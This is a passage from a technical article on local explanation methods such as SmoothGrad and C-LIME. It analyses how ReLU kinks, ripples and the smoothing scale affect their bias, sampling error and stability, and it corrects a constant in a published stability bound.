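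Chen and colleagues also tested 529 surrogates for linearity and found no significant departure from it in 466. With only 50 noisy outputs per surrogate, the test could easily miss curvature, so this is weak evidence that the models respond linearly.

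## Kinks, ripples and the loss of stability at small scales

The formulas for smoothing bias and sampling error use the derivatives of f at x, so they are misleading for ReLU networks. These networks are piecewise linear, so the Hessian is zero wherever it exists. The formulas then give zero bias and sampling error at any scale, which is correct only if all the samples stay on the same linear piece as x.

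### Curvature across linear pieces

For such a network, we can define curvature at a finite scale r as the largest difference between the gradient at x and the gradient at any input within r of x, divided by r. For a smooth f, this ratio tends to the size of H as r shrinks. For a ReLU network, it is zero until r is large enough to include a piece with a different gradient, then jumps. For max(0, t) at t = 0.05, the ratio is 0 up to r = 0.05, about 20 just beyond that, and 10 at r = 0.1.

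The smoothing bias of a ReLU network has an exact formula. If a sample lands on piece k with probability pₖ, and the gradient there is gₖ, then

smoothed gradient − ∇f(x) = Σₖ pₖ (gₖ − ∇f(x)).

For max(0, t) at t = 0.05, the gradient is 1. The smoothed gradient is 0.69 at σ = 0.1, 0.84 at σ = 0.05 and 0.994 at σ = 0.02. At σ = 0.01, it differs from 1 by less than one part in a million. Once σ is well below the distance to the kink at t = 0, the bias shrinks faster than any power of σ.

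That distance is easy to compute. As long as no ReLU unit switches on or off, each unit's input h is a linear function of x, so the unit switches at a distance of |h|/‖∇h‖. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) proves that the smallest of these distances over all units is the radius of the largest ball around x in which no unit switches. The gradient is constant inside this ball.

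The ball is usually small. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) trained fully connected networks on MNIST, a dataset of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. Throughout training, the average distance from an input to the nearest boundary between linear regions stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N, where N is the number of neurons. For 192 neurons, that is about 0.002 to 0.008.

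With 784 features, a typical Gaussian draw has length 28σ, so it can leave the ball even when σ is much smaller than the radius. But it crosses the nearest boundary only if its component perpendicular to that boundary is long enough, and this component has standard deviation σ. If the boundaries near x are flat and their distances from x are evenly spread, a draw crosses about 0.4σ/R of them on average, where R is the average distance to the nearest one. For 192 neurons and σ = 0.1, a draw crosses between 5 and 19 boundaries on average. Smilkov and colleagues recommended a σ of 10 to 20 percent of the input range, which is 0.1 to 0.2 for pixel values between 0 and 1, so SmoothGrad averages gradients from many different pieces even in this small network.

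### Exactly at a kink

The function max(0, t) has no gradient at its kink, t = 0, but C-LIME and SmoothGrad both give 1/2 there. Every other least-squares fit with symmetric samples and weights also gives 1/2, because max(0, t) equals t/2 + |t|/2, and |t| is uncorrelated with t under symmetric noise. The slope can differ under skewed noise. For example, it is 0.74 when the noise is an exponential variable shifted to have mean zero.

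A smaller σ doesn't reduce the sampling error here either. SmoothGrad averages n slopes that are each 0 or 1, so its typical error is 0.5/√n, and C-LIME's is about 0.52/√n.

Automatic differentiation, which deep-learning libraries use to compute gradients, follows a fixed convention at the kink. Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021), in *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, note that TensorFlow, PyTorch and JAX all return 0, although any value from 0 to 1 is a valid subgradient (the slope of a line that touches the curve at the kink and never rises above it). They also point out that a programmer can get any other value by rewriting the function as

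max(0, t) + s(max(0, −t) − max(0, t) + t).

The bracket is zero for every t, so the expression still equals max(0, t), but automatic differentiation returns s at t = 0. Two models with identical outputs can therefore have different gradient explanations for the same input.

The convention can even give a wrong gradient where f has no kink. The function max(0, t) − max(0, −t) equals t, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but automatic differentiation returns 0 at t = 0. C-LIME and SmoothGrad both give 1.

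In exact arithmetic, a random input almost never puts a unit exactly at its kink, but rounding makes this more likely. Bertoin and colleagues drew 1,000 sets of random weights for a network with three hidden layers of 256 units and ran the MNIST images through each. Changing the derivative assigned at the kink from 0 to 1 changed at least one training gradient for every set of weights at 16-bit precision, for 40 percent at 32-bit and for none at 64-bit. Those gradients are with respect to the weights, but a unit whose input rounds to zero can affect the gradient with respect to x in the same way. At 32 bits only a few batches of images were affected, so the choice of derivative should rarely matter for a single explanation at that precision.

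### A ripple on a straight line

A smooth model can also vary too quickly for the scale of the samples. For example, f(t) = t + 0.1 sin(100t) is a straight line with a ripple that repeats every 0.063. Its gradient is 1 + 10 cos(100t), which is 11 at t = 0 and −9 half a wavelength away. The smoothed gradient at 0 is 1 + 10 exp(−5000σ²).

| σ | Smoothed gradient at t = 0 | Smoothed gradient at t = 0.031 |
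|---|---|---|
| 0 (the gradient itself) | 11 | −9 |
| 0.001 | 10.95 | −8.95 |
| 0.01 | 7.07 | −5.07 |
| 0.02 | 2.35 | −0.35 |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The slopes 11 and 1 are each correct at their own scale. When t moves from 0 to 0.001, f rises by 0.01098, and a slope of 11 predicts 0.011. When t moves from 0 to 0.5, f rises by 0.47. A slope of 1 predicts 0.5, while a slope of 11 predicts 5.5.

A ripple can change the gradient a lot while hardly changing the output. A ripple a sin(kt) changes the output by at most a, but the slope by up to ak. With a = 0.001 and k = 10,000, the gradient at 0 is 11. Gaussian smoothing multiplies the ripple's slope by exp(−k²σ²/2). The result, ak exp(−k²σ²/2), is largest when k = 1/σ, so a ripple of height a changes the smoothed gradient by at most 0.61a/σ, whatever its frequency.

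C-LIME has a similar limit on how much its expected weights can change when the model changes. These weights are E[z f(x + z)]/σ², so if every output changes by at most ε, the weight vector moves a distance of at most 0.80ε/σ, while the gradient can change by any amount.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, apply the same reasoning to image networks. Differentiation multiplies each frequency component of the model by its frequency, and SmoothGrad filters out the high frequencies. They measured how grainy a network's explanations were by computing the average spatial frequency of each map. The table gives their results in scaled units.

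| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network with ReLU, Imagenette | 0.390 | 0.286 |
| The same design with a smoothed ReLU, Imagenette | 0.202 | 0.196 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.263 | 0.247 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.222 | 0.221 |

SmoothGrad changed the graininess of the maps far more for the ReLU network than for the smoothed network. This fits the ripple example, but graininess is an indirect measure because it describes how an explanation varies from pixel to pixel, while a ripple is a variation in f as a pixel's value changes. Mehrpanah and colleagues connect the two kinds of variation with a theorem for images in which neighboring pixels are strongly correlated. Two equally grainy maps can also highlight different parts of an image, so a small change in graininess doesn't show that the explanations agree.

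They define an "explanation gap" as the squared difference between the gradients of f and of the smoothed surrogate, summed over inputs, and they treat a larger gap as meaning that the explanation is less faithful to the model. This is reasonable for someone who wants the effect of a very small change. But for the ripple at σ = 0.05, the two slopes at t = 0 differ by 10, and the smoothed slope is much more accurate for a step of 0.5.

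Ripples also affect which method needs more samples. If f is nearly quadratic across the neighborhood, SmoothGrad has the smaller sampling error. But for the ripple at σ = 0.05, SmoothGrad averages slopes that range from −9 to 11, and its typical error with 50 samples is 1.0. C-LIME uses the outputs, which the ripple changes by at most 0.1, and its typical error is 0.2. When the ripple completes several waves within the neighborhood, SmoothGrad's error is about kσ times C-LIME's, or five times here. With d features and a ripple in only one of them, the ratio falls to kσ/√d, because the ripple adds noise to all d of C-LIME's weights.

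### How fast an explanation can change

At σ = 0.001, moving t by 0.031 changes the explanation of the ripple from 10.95 to −8.95. At σ = 0.05, the same move changes almost nothing. Theorem 2 of Agarwal and colleagues gives a general limit on such changes. If the length of the gradient never exceeds G, then moving the input by a distance δ changes the expected explanation of SmoothGrad or C-LIME by at most

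Gδ/(2σ).

The theorem's constant is wrong, as the function f(t) = |t| shows. Its gradient is −1 or 1, so G = 1. Its smoothed gradient is 2Φ(t/σ) − 1, where Φ is the standard Gaussian distribution function. The slope of this curve at t = 0 is about 0.80/σ, but the theorem's bound is 0.50/σ. With σ = 0.1, moving t from 0 to 0.01 changes the explanation by 0.080, which exceeds the bound of 0.050.

The error is a missing factor of two in the proof. Let p and q be the densities of the Gaussians around the two inputs. The proof correctly bounds the change in the explanation by G ∫|p − q|, but then replaces the integral with the total variation distance between p and q, which is half the integral. Pinsker's inequality bounds this distance by δ/(2σ). Restoring the factor of two gives a bound of Gδ/σ on the change in the explanation.

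A direct calculation gives a sharper limit. If x moves in the direction of a unit vector u, the smoothed gradient changes at a rate of E[(u·z) ∇f(x + z)]/σ². The length of this vector is at most G E|u·z|/σ². Because u·z is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, its average absolute value is σ√(2/π). The corrected limit is therefore

√(2/π) Gδ/σ ≈ 0.80Gδ/σ.

The example |t| shows that no smaller constant works. For models with jumps, such as tree ensembles, G does not indicate how C-LIME behaves. If such a model's outputs lie between 0 and 1, however, C-LIME's expected weights still change by at most 0.48δ/σ².

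Even with the correction, halving σ doubles the limit, so the trade-off between locality and stability remains. The limit can help a user choose σ when the inputs are imprecise. If the measured x may be off by 0.01, a σ of 0.08 keeps the resulting change in the expected explanation to at most 10 percent of G.

A small σ doesn't always make explanations unstable. If the gradient of f is L-Lipschitz, the smoothed gradient is too, because averaging can't make the gradient change faster. The change in the smoothed gradient between inputs δ apart is then at most the smaller of Lδ and 0.80Gδ/σ. For the ripple, L is 1,000 and G is 11, so shrinking σ below about 0.009 doesn't raise this bound. At a kink, L is infinite and only the 1/σ bound applies.

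This may explain why Agarwal and colleagues found that explanations on the bankruptcy data became stable with fewer perturbations when σ was smaller, the opposite of what their theorem suggests. To measure stability, they created 10 neighbors of each test input by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every feature, then recorded the largest L1 distance between the input's explanation and a neighbor's. Their networks used ELU units, whose slopes change continuously, so L was finite, and sampling error on a smooth model falls as σ shrinks. Sampling error clearly affected the results, because SmoothGrad appeared more stable than C-LIME even though the two have the same expected explanations for these networks.

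### What a gradient reveals about nearby predictions

The gradient of 11 correctly describes how f responds to tiny changes, but it gives a poor idea of f at t = 0.5. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) study this problem in general in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They suppose the user already knows that f belongs to some class of functions, such as all linear functions. The user can rule out every function in the class with a different output at x after seeing the prediction there, and those with a different explanation at x after also seeing the explanation.

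An explanation is non-trivial if it rules out at least one more function than the prediction did. To be informative, it must also make the remaining set less complex. Günther and colleagues use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can fit random labels. For a set S of functions, it is

Rₙ(S) = E[max over g in S of (1/n) Σ yᵢ g(xᵢ)],

where the n inputs xᵢ are random and each label yᵢ is −1 or 1 with equal probability. (Strictly, the maximum is a supremum.) An explanation is informative if Rₙ is strictly smaller after the user sees it.

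The table lists their results for the gradient at x.

| What the user knows about f | Is the gradient informative? |
|---|---|
| Linear, with bounded weights | yes |
| Differentiable and within ε of such a linear function | no |
| Differentiable, with outputs between −1 and 1 | no |
| A polynomial of any degree, with outputs between −1 and 1 | no |
| A polynomial with bounded degree and coefficients | yes |
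| Bounded gradient that is also β-Lipschitz | yes |
| Linear on each of several known pieces, with bounded weights | yes |

The proof for all differentiable functions starts with a small ball around x that contains none of the n random inputs, which exists because the inputs almost surely miss x. Given any function g with the right prediction at x, we can replace g with f close to x and join the two smoothly inside the ball. The new function has the same gradient as f at x and the same values as g at the n inputs, so it fits the labels as well as g does. Knowing the gradient therefore doesn't reduce the complexity. For polynomials of any degree, the proof instead uses the fact that, for any finite set of points, some polynomial passes through them and has the required gradient at x.

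Limiting the size of the gradient isn't enough to prevent this, because the gradient could still change completely within a tiny distance. If the gradient is β-Lipschitz, however, then

|f(y) − f(x) − ∇f(x)·(y − x)| ≤ (β/2)‖y − x‖²,

so the gradient at x restricts the predictions at nearby inputs. Polynomials with bounded degree and coefficients satisfy this condition on a bounded set of inputs.

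"Informative" is a weak requirement, because any reduction in complexity counts. The ripple's gradient is Lipschitz with β = 1,000, so its value at 0 is informative to a user who knows this bound. For a step of 0.01, it predicts a rise of 0.11, with an error of at most 0.05. For a step of 0.1, it predicts a rise of 1.1, but the error can be as large as 5, so the prediction is useless. In general, the possible error is as large as the predicted change once a step along the gradient reaches 2‖∇f(x)‖/β, which is 0.022 here. Günther and colleagues leave open which values of β still allow useful explanations.

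They group LIME and SmoothGrad with gradient explanations but prove their results only for the raw gradient. They expect many of these results to extend to smoothed gradients if the neighborhood is small. For the class of all differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1, we can show that C-LIME and SmoothGrad are uninformative at any fixed σ. To fit the labels of the n random inputs, we add a very narrow spike to f at each one. The spikes barely change C-LIME's expected weights, and a slight adjustment elsewhere restores them exactly, as long as f isn't already at −1 or 1 everywhere.

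A function within ε of a straight line is different. C-LIME's expected weights differ from the line's slopes w by at most 0.80ε/σ, so with a large enough σ they pin down the overall trend. If the weights are v, then f(y) differs from f(x) + v·(y − x) by at most

2ε + 0.80ε‖y − x‖/σ.

As σ shrinks, this guarantee becomes worthless. For this class, then, a wider neighborhood provides information about other predictions that the gradient cannot.

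A developer can also make a gradient informative by reporting how stable it is. According to Günther and colleagues, an explanation that includes a radius and a limit on how fast the gradient changes within it is informative even if the user otherwise knows only that the gradient is bounded. Without such a guarantee or an assurance that the model is simple, they consider current local explanations unsuitable for audits and for high-risk uses under the European Union's AI Act.

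For a ReLU network, the radius that Lee and colleagues compute could serve as this guarantee, because f is exactly linear within that radius. But in a 192-neuron network like those of Hanin and Rolnick, the guarantee would typically cover only changes to the image with a total length of less than 0.01.
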